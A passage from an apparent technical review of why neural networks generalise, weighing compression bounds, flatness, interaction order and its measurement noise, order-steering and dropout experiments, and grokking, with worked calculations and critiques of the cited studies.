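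To make the models compressible enough, they restricted training with a method called SubLoRA. It writes the weights as

*θ* = *θ*₀ + LoRA(*Pw*),

where *θ*₀ is the starting point. LoRA limits the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this could reduce a million adjustable numbers to 8,000. SubLoRA reduces them further by computing the entries of the thin matrices from a much shorter list of numbers, *w*, using a projection *P*. Training adjusts only *w*. A longer *w* fits the text better but takes more bits to store, so the researchers looked for the length that gave the best bound. LoRA without the short list gave no informative bound on how often the model's top prediction is wrong. SubLoRA did, and it also gave one for the usual loss.

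A restricted model of this kind may differ a lot from one that people would use. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), members of the same group count tokens instead of documents as data points. If each document has 1,000 tokens, *m* becomes 1,000 times as large, and so can the file, approximately, for the same bound. Wilson reports that this work and a 2025 paper by Finzi and colleagues give informative bounds for models with billions of weights, without forcing the weights into a small subspace. He also reports that the bounds can become tighter as models grow, because larger models can be more compressible after training. According to Wilson, Finzi and colleagues' bounds also reproduce known laws for how a language model's loss falls as the model and the amount of text grow.

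A tight bound on a network's test error can still be a poor explanation of why it generalises. Zhang and Louis separated the compression bound for image classifiers into the training error of the compressed network and a penalty for its complexity. The training error was large and rose towards the test error as they added training examples. The divergence that measures complexity hardly changed with the number of examples, on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Much of the bound therefore came from the compressed network's training error, whereas ordinary networks fit their training data almost perfectly. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the possibility of compressing a network is itself informative. The similar performance makes the bound useful in practice, but it does not explain how a network with no training errors generalises.

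Zhang and Louis prefer a bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues derived from PAC-Bayes theory for tasks with two classes. If *P*(*U*) is the probability that a network with random weights fits all *m* training examples, then

−ln(1 − average true risk) ≤ (ln(1/*P*(*U*)) + ln(2*m*/*δ*)) / (*m* − 1).

With 10,000 examples, *δ* = 5% and *P*(*U*) = 2^(−1,000), the average true risk is at most 6.8%. The bound assumes that training picks among the fitting functions in proportion to their probability in random networks. In tests by Zhang and Louis, it correctly ranked two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty. But they estimated *P*(*U*) with a Gaussian process, so the bound cannot reflect any benefit from features a network learns.

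### Flatness

A solution is flat if small changes to the network's weights hardly raise the loss on the training data, and sharp if they raise it a lot. According to a proposal from the 1990s, flat solutions generalise better.

The main argument for linking flatness to simplicity comes from description length. If changing a weight by 0.01 does no harm, we don't need to store it to six decimal places. Doubling the tolerance for every weight saves one bit per weight. Flat regions also take up more volume, so random weights are more likely to fall into them. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore suggest that flat solutions are the ones that compute simple functions.

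One measure of flatness is the effective dimension, Σ *λ_i*/(*λ_i* + *α*), where each *λ_i* is the curvature of the loss in one direction and *α* sets the scale. With *α* = 1, a direction of curvature 100 adds 0.99 to the sum and one of curvature 0.01 adds 0.01, so the sum roughly counts the sharp directions. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Wilson shows that the effective dimension rises with width until the network can fit all the training data, then falls along with the test loss. This is a correlation across widths, and wider networks differ in other ways too.

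Dinh and colleagues (2017) raised a serious objection, which both Wilson and Zhang and Louis discuss. Suppose a hidden unit sets negative values to zero and passes on positive ones unchanged. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same. But the same change to an outgoing weight now has ten times the effect on the output, so the curvature in that direction is 100 times as large. Rescaling can therefore make any such solution look arbitrarily sharp without affecting how it generalises.

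Wilson accepts that curvature depends on how one writes the weights, but says the same is true of gradient descent and weight decay, which are useful anyway. In his view, contrived counterexamples do not refute a connection that has a known mechanism. Other researchers measure the effect on the output of changing each weight by a percentage of its own size, such as 1%, instead of by a fixed amount. This effect is the same before and after the rescaling. Zhang and Louis report that such normalised measures are more reliably related to test error than raw curvature, though they still found reversals in them after small changes to training.

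The probability that random weights produce a given function avoids the objection because it is a property of the function, not of one setting of the weights. Rescaling a trained network's weights without changing its function therefore cannot change this probability.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, reduces the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights rather than the loss at the weights themselves. Zhang and Louis note that it typically improves test accuracy. This supports aiming for flatness in practice, but the method also changes which function the network learns, so the improvement may not come from flatness itself.

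## Is order a property of the network or of the measurement?

Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing any of its outputs. Interaction order does not depend on how one writes the weights, but the same output scores can have different orders in different expansions. Even within one expansion, the orders change with the choice of input parts, the baseline and the fitting procedure. The decline in transfer rates as order increases could therefore come partly from the network and partly from the measurement.

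### Two expansions of the same function

Interaction order describes each input part by a variable *x* that is 1 if the part is visible and 0 if it is masked. The Fourier expansion uses a variable *s* that is +1 or −1 instead. Since *x* = (1 + *s*)/2, an AND of two parts is

*x*₁*x*₂ = ¼(1 + *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₁*s*₂).

The single interaction of order 2 has become four Fourier terms of equal size. In general, an AND of *k* parts becomes 2^*k* terms, one for each subset of the parts, each with coefficient 2^(−*k*).

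Parity, by contrast, has an AND interaction on every non-empty set *S*, with value (−2)^(|*S*| − 1), but its Fourier expansion has only a constant and one term of degree *k*. As before, parity is scored 1 for odd and 0 for even. The table compares the two functions for ten parts.

| Function | AND interactions | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| AND | one, of order 10 and size 1 | 1,024, of degrees 0 to 10, each of size 1/1,024 |
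| Parity | 1,023, with sizes from 1 at order 1 to 512 at order 10 | a constant and one term of degree 10, each of size 1/2 |

In the Fourier expansion of the AND, a quarter of the squared weight is at degree 5 and 0.1% is at degree 10. A researcher using this expansion would call the function a mixture of medium complexity, while another researcher, using a different measure, would call it as complex as possible.

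The highest order is the same in both expansions, because both are polynomials for the score in the same variables. This is little help in practice, since a real network almost always has at least a tiny contribution at the highest possible order. The generalisation argument depends on how much strength lies at each order, which differs between the expansions. Quanshi Zhang and colleagues accept that ANDs and ORs are not the only possible representation, and describe their method as projecting a network's patterns onto the space of interactions.

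### Dividing the score between ANDs and ORs

The group chooses the mixture of ANDs and ORs with the smallest total strength. This rule does not always determine the order. Suppose each of two parts adds 1 to the score when it is visible. The obvious description has two interactions of order 1, with a total strength of 2. But

*x*₁ + *x*₂ = (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) + (*x*₁ OR *x*₂),

so two interactions of order 2 describe the same scores, also with a total strength of 2. The fit can return either description or any mixture of them. Whenever two parts push the score in the same direction independently, it can move strength between orders 1 and 2 at no cost.

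The rule can also select a higher order than necessary. For example, suppose a score is 1 when one or two of three parts are visible, and 0 when none or all of them are. Six AND interactions of orders 1 and 2 describe this score with a total strength of 6. An OR of all three parts minus an AND of all three also describes it, with a total strength of only 2. The rule therefore selects the second description, which has two interactions of order 3, even though the function has no third-order term in either of the expansions above.

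The refitting experiment described earlier shows how unstable the fit can be. The 21% overlap was the highest of four that Chen and colleagues reported for two BERT models. The lowest was 11%, for the AND interactions of the smaller model. They also compared the 50 strongest interactions of the two models on one sentence from a film review. Separate fits found 16 interactions in common (32%) and their joint fit found 25 (50%), although the networks and the sentence were the same.

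### Parts and baselines

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one part. Chen and colleagues give the idiom "raining cats and dogs" as an example of an AND between four words. For the 2026 experiments, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues selected meaningful phrases by hand, which could contain several words. Treating the idiom as one phrase would make its order 1 instead of 4.

The measured order also leaves out the parts that always stay visible, which are 15 of the 25 blocks in the experiments on photographs. If a network uses a combination of five blocks and only two of them are among the ten selected, the measured order is 2. A combination of ten blocks scattered at random over the photograph would have a measured order of only 4 on average. Some of the interactions that transfer well at order 1 may therefore join one selected block to many that always stay visible.

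Chen and colleagues also leave some parts visible, and say their interactions explain only what happens between the selected parts. As a check, they analysed sentences of 15 tokens with a BERT model and treated every token as a part. The salient interactions still reproduced the scores well, so their sparsity doesn't depend on leaving parts visible, at least for short sentences.

Masking may also distort the measurement, because a photograph with blocks missing is unlike anything in the training set, and the network may respond to the mask as well as to the missing content. For example, it might respond to the length of the masked area's border. Two separate square blocks have a total border of eight block sides, but two neighbouring blocks have a border of only six. The formula would then give an interaction between neighbouring blocks even if the photograph contained no joint pattern.

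The baseline can change the order even when the masked input looks normal. If a network multiplies two numbers, both equal to 3, a baseline of 0 gives only one interaction, the pair, with a strength of 9. With a baseline of 1, each number contributes 2 and the pair contributes 4. With a baseline of 2, each number still contributes 2, but the pair contributes only 1. The share of strength at order 2 falls from 100% to 50% to 20%, for the same network and the same input.

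The group examined this problem in *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values*, which reports that most masking methods cannot remove existing patterns without triggering new ones. The paper proposes learning the baseline values that remove the most patterns. In the multiplication example, this rule would presumably give a baseline of 0, which leaves one interaction instead of three. This makes the choice of baseline less arbitrary, but the order still depends on the decision to prefer few patterns.

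Later experiments by the group used different baselines. Chen and colleagues masked parts of handwritten digits with black patches, which look like the background. For three-dimensional objects, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues moved all the points of a masked part to the centre of the object, which creates a shape that no real object has.

### Noise that grows with order

If the masked scores have independent errors with variance *σ*², the error in an interaction has variance 2*σ*² at order 1 and 64*σ*² at order 6, as explained earlier. Chen and colleagues use this result to explain why high-order interactions are unstable, but do not apply it to transfer rates. The argument that follows is this report's own.

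"Error" here means a difference between networks that comes from chance in training, such as different starting weights, because a trained network usually gives the same score each time it receives the same masked input. For example, two networks might have the same real interactions, three of which have order 6 and a strength 1.2 times the salience threshold, while each score has an error with a standard deviation of one twentieth of the threshold. In the 2026 experiments, that standard deviation would be 0.1% of the average difference between the scores of a full and a fully masked input.

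At order 6, the errors in the interactions have a standard deviation of 0.4 times the threshold, so a real interaction falls below the threshold 31% of the time in each network. Of the other 207 sets of order 6, between two and three exceed the threshold by chance in each network. Only about a third of the interactions found in the first network would transfer to the second. At order 1, over 99% of interactions with the same strength would transfer. This large gap between the orders would appear even though the two networks had learned exactly the same features.

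This calculation uses plain AND interactions, so it may exaggerate the problem for fitted ones. The fit's 2% tolerance is 20 times the typical error in the example, so fitting could remove most of this noise. Without it, about 14 of the 56 interactions of orders 8 to 10 would exceed the threshold by chance, but Quanshi Zhang and colleagues found very few salient interactions of these orders in language models.

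Independence is also only an assumption. Two versions of a photograph that differ in one block look similar, so their errors are probably similar too, and similar errors partly cancel in the Harsanyi formula. Suppose that the errors of two versions that differ in *d* parts have a correlation of *ρ*^*d*. The variance of an interaction's error is then

(2(1 − *ρ*))^|*S*| *σ*².

The table gives this variance in units of *σ*².

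| Correlation *ρ* | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 6 | Order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 11 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The noise grows with order only if *ρ* is below one half. Above that, high-order interactions are the more precisely measured ones.

The spindle that random interactions form in untrained networks is some evidence of the size of *ρ*. With ten parts, the formula puts the peak at order 6 if *ρ* is 0, at order 5 if it is 0.5 and at order 3 if it is 0.9. A peak in the middle would be consistent with a *ρ* of around 0.5, at which noise hardly depends on order. But the sparse fit may shift the peak, and errors in trained networks may be correlated differently. Even with a *ρ* of 0.5, noise would produce more false interactions at order 6 than at order 1, because there are 21 times as many sets of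 six parts as single parts.

### Networks trained on the same data

The two networks in the 2026 experiment were trained on different halves of a dataset, so they differed in both their data and the chance events of training. The best test would be to train two networks of the same design on the same half, from different starting weights, and measure their agreement at each order. If agreement at order 6 were much higher than the third found in 2026, the low transfer rate would be evidence that high-order interactions depend on accidents of the training data, but not if agreement were again about a third. Fitting the same network twice would show how much disagreement comes from the fit alone.

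The group has published parts of this comparison, but apparently not the agreement at each order between two networks that differ only in their starting weights. In the closest test, Chen and colleagues compared two BERT models trained on the same film reviews, and a ResNet-20 with a VGG-16, both trained to distinguish the handwritten digit 3 from other digits. In both pairs, the networks shared low-order interactions more often than high-order ones, so agreement can fall with order even when the training data are the same. However, the networks in each pair had different architectures, and the test included no matching pair trained on different data, so it can't show whether agreement would then fall more steeply.

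Junpeng Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, measured the average order of all the interactions in an image. They trained networks on the same CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights. The images with a high average order in one network were almost entirely different from those in another, although the networks were about equally accurate.

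They then separated the effect of the early layers from that of the data. They copied the same early layers from a trained network into two ResNet-56 networks, then trained the later layers of each on separate sets of 1,000 images. The two networks agreed fairly well on which test images had a high order. Two networks with different early layers agreed much less, even when trained on the same images. Copying only the first layer was enough to produce similar results in networks trained on different images.

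These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that high-order interactions mainly record accidents of the training data. Chance in the early layers seems to matter more. Part of the agreement may come from the measurement, though, because the researchers mask images inside the network, so two networks with the same layers up to that point feed the same masked features into their remaining layers. Two networks can also have the same average order for an image even if their individual interactions differ.

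Using several comparison networks could help to distinguish missed interactions from accidental ones. Suppose an interaction of order 6 is real, but each comparison network has only a 33% chance of showing it. The chance that at least one network shows it is 70% with three networks and 86% with five. If instead two thirds of the interactions are accidents of the original network, the share found should stay near one third as networks are added, apart from chance matches. The test that He and colleagues ran with several comparison networks does not settle this, because they report only distributions over orders, not transfer rates. They consider it an open problem whether an interaction found in only one of several comparison networks generalises.

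### Agreement between models and methods

In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), Li and Zhang conceded that existing studies had not sufficiently supported the claim that interactions are real units of a network's computation, and set four requirements for testing it. The group has since made agreement between different networks an important part of its case for the claim.

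Chen and colleagues found that the interactions of two language models, LLaMA and Aquila-7B, were much more similar than those of the two BERT models, and suggest that large models are better at removing wrongly learned interactions. If the fit were unstable enough to hide real agreement, it should have hidden it in the large models too. LLaMA and OPT-1.3B also had similar interactions, but they predicted the next word of a document while the BERT models classified reviews, so the task may explain some of the difference.

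Research outside the group also points to sparse, mostly low-order structure. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) analyses language models with the Fourier expansion instead of ANDs and ORs. For example, in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", a method that scores each word separately treats "never" and "fails" as positive, whereas SPEX identifies the double negative as an interaction.

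SPEX can handle about 1,000 input parts, too many to test every set, since there are over 8 trillion sets of five parts alone. It chooses masks that add up the Fourier coefficients in 256 groups. If a group contains only one large coefficient, changing the masks in a planned way flips its sign in a pattern that depends on which parts are in that coefficient's set. An error-correcting code, like those that repair damaged messages, then identifies the parts from this pattern. With the published settings, 1,000 parts require roughly 38,000 runs of the model.

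Kang and colleagues tested the resulting formula on 10,000 random masks for each input. This tests prediction, unlike the *R*² of 0.997 mentioned earlier. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately.

The low degree partly results from the method, whose error-correcting code can reliably identify only sets of up to about five parts. Kang and colleagues chose this limit because most of the important sets they found were smaller. The formula should predict poorly if a model relies mainly on much larger sets, but the test could miss this because random masks hide about half of the parts. An AND of ten parts is complete in only one of 1,024 masks, so the test would hardly detect it even if the network depended heavily on it when reading the full text.

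*ProxySPEX* (2025) describes a follow-up method that first fits decision trees to the masked outputs and needs about a tenth as many runs of the model. It relies on the observation that large interactions usually occur together with interactions between some of the same parts. This resembles the staircase functions discussed earlier, in which simple terms help a network learn complicated ones. However, a single AND produces the same pattern, because its Fourier expansion has a term for every subset of its parts. The observation does suggest that language models rarely compute isolated parities, which lack these smaller terms.

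The Fourier expansion can also be used to test the noise argument. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on AND interactions failed in practice because the AND expansion amplifies noise. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all masked scores, with some of the signs reversed. With ten parts and independent errors, the variance of its error is *σ*²/1,024 at every degree. If transfer rates measured with Fourier coefficients still fell with degree, noise amplification could not be the reason.

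## Does changing the order of features change test performance?

If high-order features cause poor generalisation, a network trained to rely on them less should do better on new data. Researchers have tested this by steering networks towards features of particular orders, by deleting interactions from trained networks, and by using dropout, a common training technique that weakens interactions.

### Steering a network towards certain orders

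The 2025 experiment by Deng and colleagues compares a network's scores for two masked versions of the same image. In one version a random share *r*₁ of the image's parts is visible. The other shows the same parts and some more, a share *r*₂ in total. For each class, the researchers compute

Δ*u* = *v*(share *r*₂ visible) − (*r*₂/*r*₁) × *v*(share *r*₁ visible).

On average, the factor *r*₂/*r*₁ cancels the effects of single parts and leaves only joint effects. For example, with ten parts, *r*₁ = 0.2 and *r*₂ = 0.5, the first score contains the effects of five single parts and the second contains the effects of two, which the formula multiplies by 2.5 to match the first. Δ*u* includes context orders up to a share *r*₂ of all parts, with the most weight on those near *r*₁.

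The researchers then treat Δ*u* as the network's ordinary class scores. Their encouraging loss is low when Δ*u* alone picks the right class. Their suppressing loss is low when Δ*u* gives every class the same probability, which makes it useless for classification. They add one or both to the usual training loss.

To make low-order networks, they suppressed Δ*u* with *r*₁ = 0.7 and *r*₂ = 1. For middle-order networks, they encouraged it with *r*₁ = 0.3 and *r*₂ = 0.7. For high-order networks, they suppressed it with *r*₁ = 0 and *r*₂ = 0.5. In this last case, Δ*u* is the score with half of the parts visible minus the score with everything masked. Measurements after training showed that the pair effects had moved to the intended context orders.

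These recipes target context order, but we can also calculate how their suppressing losses affect an AND of *k* parts. If the image has many parts, a version that shows a fraction *r* of them includes all *k* with probability *r*^*k*. Δ*u* therefore contains a fraction 1 − 0.7^(*k*−1) of the interaction in the low-order recipe and 0.5^*k* in the high-order recipe.

| Share of an AND interaction that the loss suppresses | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 5 | Order 10 |
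|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order recipe | 0% | 30% | 76% | 96% |
| High-order recipe | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

Both recipes thus also push interaction order in the intended direction.

### Lower loss, similar accuracy

The table shows the results for image classifiers. The training losses and gaps come from the 2025 paper, and each test loss is the sum of the two. The accuracies in the last column come from the 2021 paper by Deng and colleagues, because the main text of the 2025 paper gives none for these networks. The 2021 paper used the same recipes, except for a weaker suppressing loss for some networks on Tiny-ImageNet, but its accuracies may come from different training runs than the losses.

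| Data and network | Type | Training loss | Loss gap | Test loss | Test accuracy, 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | low-order | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.477 | 86.97 |
| | normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 88.52 |
| | high-order | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.765 | 88.68 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | low-order | 0.059 | 0.396 | 0.455 | 89.99 |
| | normal | 0.002 | 0.507 | 0.509 | 90.50 |
| | high-order | 0.002 | 0.614 | 0.616 | 90.84 |
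| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | low-order | 0.188 | 1.66 | 1.85 | 58.68 |
| | normal | 0.016 | 2.76 | 2.78 | 56.00 |
| | high-order | 0.027 | 2.88 | 2.91 | 56.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | low-order | 0.226 | 1.75 | 1.98 | 55.60 |
| | normal | 0.006 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 56.16 |
| | high-order | 0.011 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 55.36 |

The low-order networks had the smallest gap and the lowest test loss in all four comparisons, so their smaller gap is not just a result of fitting the training data less well. On this measure, the experiment supports the view based on interaction order.

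Changing the order of features did not consistently raise or lower test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the low-order networks made more mistakes than the normal ones, and the high-order networks made the fewest. On Tiny-ImageNet the low-order AlexNet was 2.7 points better than the normal one, but the low-order VGG-16 was slightly worse. For a third architecture, VGG-19, the low-order version was 0.9 points worse than the normal one on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points better on Tiny-ImageNet. Averaged over all six comparisons, accuracy was 72.7% for low-order networks, 72.4% for normal ones and 72.5% for high-order ones. In 2021 Deng and colleagues concluded that a network doesn't need to use or avoid any particular order to classify well.

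Their later experiments on the census and television news data are consistent with this. The high-order networks reached almost 100% training accuracy and the low-order ones much less, yet Deng and colleagues describe the final test accuracies as "surprisingly close". They attribute this to the high-order networks' better fit being balanced by worse generalisation.

Loss can change when accuracy doesn't, because loss also depends on confidence. Suppose a network for a two-class task gets every training example and 90% of test examples right, and always gives its chosen class a probability of 99.9%. Its training loss is 0.001 and its test loss is 0.69. If it gave the same answers with a probability of 90%, its training loss would be 0.105 and its test loss 0.33, so the gap between them would fall from 0.69 to 0.22. The low-order networks in the table also have a higher training loss and a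 lower test loss.

The suppressing loss encourages low-confidence predictions of this kind. Halving all of a network's scores halves Δ*u* and lowers the penalty, without changing the relative strength of the orders. In the low-order recipe *r*₂ is 1, so the penalty acts directly on the scores for complete images, whereas in the high-order recipe it acts only on the scores for masked images. This may be why only the low-order networks have a training loss far above that of the normal networks.

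A fair comparison would include networks trained with an ordinary penalty on confident predictions, which the main text of the 2025 paper does not report. A simpler check is to divide a normal network's scores by a constant, chosen on separate data to minimise the loss. This does not change any of the network's answers. If it lowered the test loss to that of the low-order network, we would not need order to explain the difference in loss.

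The low-order recipe also trains the network on incomplete images, with 30% of the parts missing, and pushes its scores for them to be proportional to its scores for the complete image. Training on altered images can improve generalisation by itself, so it might also explain AlexNet's gain on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Manipulated and incomplete inputs

Order had a much clearer effect on adversarial inputs, which fits the noise theorem. For a five-layer network on the census data, accuracy under attack was 42.4% for the low-order version, 38.2% for the normal one, 15.9% for the middle-order one and 7.3% for the high-order one. The ranking was the same on the television news data, but accuracy only ranged from 29.8% to 22.0%. For these tests, Deng and colleagues trained the low- and high-order networks with stronger recipes that combined encouraging and suppressing losses.

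Deng and colleagues also tested image classifiers on incomplete images. The high-order networks were much more accurate when the missing patches were all at the edges of the image than when the same number were missing at random. The low-order networks did about equally well in both cases, or better with random patches missing. The researchers conclude that high-order networks rely more on the overall structure of an object. However, the high-order networks were trained to give no confident answer when a random half of the image is missing, which partly explains their poor accuracy on such images.

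### Deleting interactions that do not transfer

A network's score is a sum of contributions, so after training, He and colleagues could subtract the salient interactions that did not transfer to their second network and recalculate the loss from what was left. They did this for image classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet and bird photographs, and for language models on film reviews, including a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights.

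The gap between training and test loss shrank considerably, mainly because training loss rose, while test loss hardly changed. He and colleagues take this to confirm that the deleted interactions were the fundamental cause of overfitting.

Much of this result follows from the definition of transfer. The second network was trained on the test data, and the deletion keeps only the interactions that both networks have. For every image, training or test, exactly one of the two networks has therefore seen the image and its label. If the networks have the same design and similar amounts of training data, the surviving interactions should be similar for training and test images. The gap would then shrink even if the deleted interactions had never caused a mistake.

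Deleting interactions at random could also narrow the gap between training and test loss. If deletion halved a score of 8, typical of a confident correct answer, the loss would rise from 0.0003 to 0.018, but halving a score of −2, a wrong answer, would lower the loss from 2.13 to 1.31. Training images mostly have high positive scores, while wrong answers are more common among test images. A useful control would delete randomly chosen interactions with the same total strength.

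The nearly constant test loss is the more informative result. If the deleted interactions had made the network fail on new images, removing them should have reduced the test loss, especially as the test labels helped determine which to remove. The deleted interactions seem to have made the network more confident on training images while doing little net harm on new ones, like the memorised exceptions in Kalimeris and colleagues' theorem. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of order, because it selected interactions by whether they transferred. A test of order would delete the high-order interactions whether or not they transferred, and measure the change in test accuracy.

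### Dropout and a direct penalty on interactions

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's activations or inputs to zero at each training step. Its inventors wanted to stop units from becoming useful only in combination with particular others. In *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, Hao Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) measured the joint effects of pairs of units, averaged over all context orders. Dropout reduced these effects in AlexNet and several VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. Most of their strength was at low context orders, and dropout weakened the low-order effects too, so it did not act only on complex patterns.

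The researchers also designed a penalty that directly targets interactions. At each step, it selects two small random groups of units in one layer and penalises the square of their joint effect on the output. They trained most of their networks on only a tenth of the training images, because networks trained on all of them overfit too little to show a clear effect. The table gives test accuracies in per cent and, for the penalty, the best result among the four or five strengths they tried.

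| Data | Network | Neither | Dropout | Interaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 66.2 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | VGG-16 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 42.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | VGG-19 | 37.6 | 32.6 | 45.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 52.2 |
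| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 49.6 |

Dropout raised accuracy in five of these networks and lowered it in three. Hao Zhang and colleagues attribute its failures in ResNets to a known conflict with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training. The interaction penalty raised accuracy by 3 to 9 points at its best strength. Choosing that strength by test accuracy slightly overstates the gain, but 37 of the 38 combinations of network and strength gave higher accuracy than training with neither method. On a larger task, estimating gender from photographs of faces, the gains were below 1 point.

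These are the best results for any intervention on interactions discussed here, because accuracy improved as well as loss. They support weakening interactions in general when data are scarce, but provide little evidence about order, since the penalty applies to joint effects at every context order. The penalty also falls when a network shrinks all its scores, so an ordinary penalty on large scores would again be a useful comparison.

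Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) show in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that dropout weakens the signal from which a network learns an interaction, and that it does so more for interactions of higher order, meaning those that involve more inputs. They define an interaction as the part of a function that no smaller group of inputs can explain, on average over the data. For independent inputs that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, these interactions are the terms of the Fourier expansion. If dropout removes each input with probability *p*, all *k* inputs of an interaction survive with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the signal shrinks by the same factor. At *p* = 0.5, it falls to 50% of its original strength at order 1 and to about 6% at order 4.

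This cancels only part of the growth in the number of possible interactions, although they argue that it cancels roughly all of it. With 25 inputs, the number of possible interactions peaks at 5.2 million at orders 12 and 13. Multiplied by the survival probability at *p* = 0.5, it peaks at about 4,200 at order 8, compared with 12.5 at order 1.

Lengerich and colleagues trained small networks on 1,500 examples with 25 inputs and random labels, to see which interactions the networks would learn from noise. More dropout weakened the learned effects and shifted them towards low orders. In wider networks, dropping inputs still reduced high-order interactions, but dropping activations had little effect on them. Weight decay had only a modest effect on high-order interactions until it was so strong that the networks learned constant functions.

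If dropout helps by suppressing false interactions, it should hurt when the true interactions are complex. Lengerich and colleagues tested this by adding a class to a collection of newsgroup posts and making that class depend jointly on one, two or three extra inputs. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one extra input to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. The evidence for this trend is weak, because with two extra inputs, accuracy was between 38% and 40% at every dropout rate from 0 to 0.5 and varied by 1 to 3 points between runs.

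The result was clearer for data on bicycle hire in New York, where the networks predicted new data best without any dropout, and did worse at high dropout rates. Demand for bicycles depends on combinations of two or three inputs, because people's travel follows hourly, daily and weekly cycles.

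## Do simple features generalise when the task is not simple?

Low-order features may generalise because they are simple, or because most tasks that people give networks have simple rules. Both explanations imply that these features generalise on photographs, but only the first implies that they also generalise on tasks with complicated rules.

### The averaging argument

Suppose each input to a task consists of ten bits, and a network learns the labels of 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The other 512 could have any combination of two labels, and each combination has an opposite in which every label is flipped. If the network is right on 70% of the unseen inputs under one combination, it is right on 30% under the opposite one, so its average accuracy over all combinations is 50%. This is true of every learning method, including one that prefers the most complicated functions. *Do We Always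 Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites the general result, the no-free-lunch theorem, as a reason to look for tasks on which a preference for simple functions does harm.

A preference for low-degree terms can reduce test error only if some tasks are more common than others. If all labellings were equally common, the preference would suit few of them. With ten inputs, only 56 of the 1,024 terms in the Fourier expansion have degree 2 or less, so a random labelling has on average about 5% of its squared weight on those terms.

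The argument applies to test error but not to the generalisation gap. If training and test examples come from the same source and there are enough of them, low-order functions have a small gap on any task, because their capacity is small. But on random labels, even the best of these functions gets nearly half of the training examples wrong too. Their test error is low only if one of them fits the data, which depends on the task.

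### Modular addition and grokking

Some networks fit their training data early but generalise only after many more training steps. Researchers call this delay grokking and typically observe it on arithmetic. Teney, Jiang and colleagues studied it on addition modulo 27, where 20 + 10 = 3. They trained a network on a random 80% of the 729 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network had 54 inputs, one for each possible value of each number, and a single hidden layer of 256 units. They trained it for up to 60,000 steps, without weight decay.

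Teney and colleagues compared two versions of the nonlinear step. One was the ReLU, the usual choice, which sets negative values to zero. The other was a curve they had fitted to the task using only training data. It looked like a sine wave, which suits the task because remainders also repeat at regular intervals. With the fitted curve, the network generalised about ten times as fast, and the delay practically disappeared. On arithmetic tasks of this kind, networks with ReLUs either never generalised or did so late and then stayed accurate. Some networks with fitted curves lost test accuracy after long training, and the researchers cannot yet explain why.

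They conclude that grokking results from a mismatch between the task and the functions that the architecture favours. This agrees with two earlier proposals they mention. One is that grokking occurs because networks learn low frequencies first, and the other is that it is linked to a poor match between the target and the network's initial features.

Interaction order does not help explain the delay. If each number counts as one part of the input, a function of two numbers has no interactions above order 2. A network that has memorised the training sums and one that has learned to add can therefore both rely on order-2 interactions, although only the second generalises. The two networks differ in whether one rule governs the interactions for all pairs of numbers.

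In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) varied the frequency of the target instead. The input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The label was 1 if the remainder of their sum after division by *M* was at most *M*/2, and 0 otherwise. They used *M* = 10, 7 and 4. A smaller *M* makes the label change more often as the sum grows, but the label depends on the whole list in all three versions.

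Networks with ReLUs solved only the version with *M* = 10. They could fit the training data of the other two perfectly but failed on new lists. Some networks with other nonlinear steps, such as a sine or a bell curve, solved all three versions, but only after the researchers multiplied the input of each nonlinear step by a suitable constant. This makes random networks compute more complex functions. The best constant was larger for smaller *M*. Some kinds of nonlinear step failed whatever the constant, so matching the complexity of the target is not enough to generalise.

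The researchers also built a network that has no preference among frequencies, and found it practically useless. Chiang and colleagues had found that randomly drawn weights generalised as long as they fitted the training data, but their experiment did not work with this network. This supports Wilson's view that the architecture provides much of the preference for simple functions.

Parity is a clearer test of order because it is a single Fourier term. Göring and colleagues list the parity of a few inputs among the targets that networks can provably learn from far fewer examples than kernel methods need. A network that has learned the rule is correct on every new input, however many variables the rule combines.

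### Misleading simple cues

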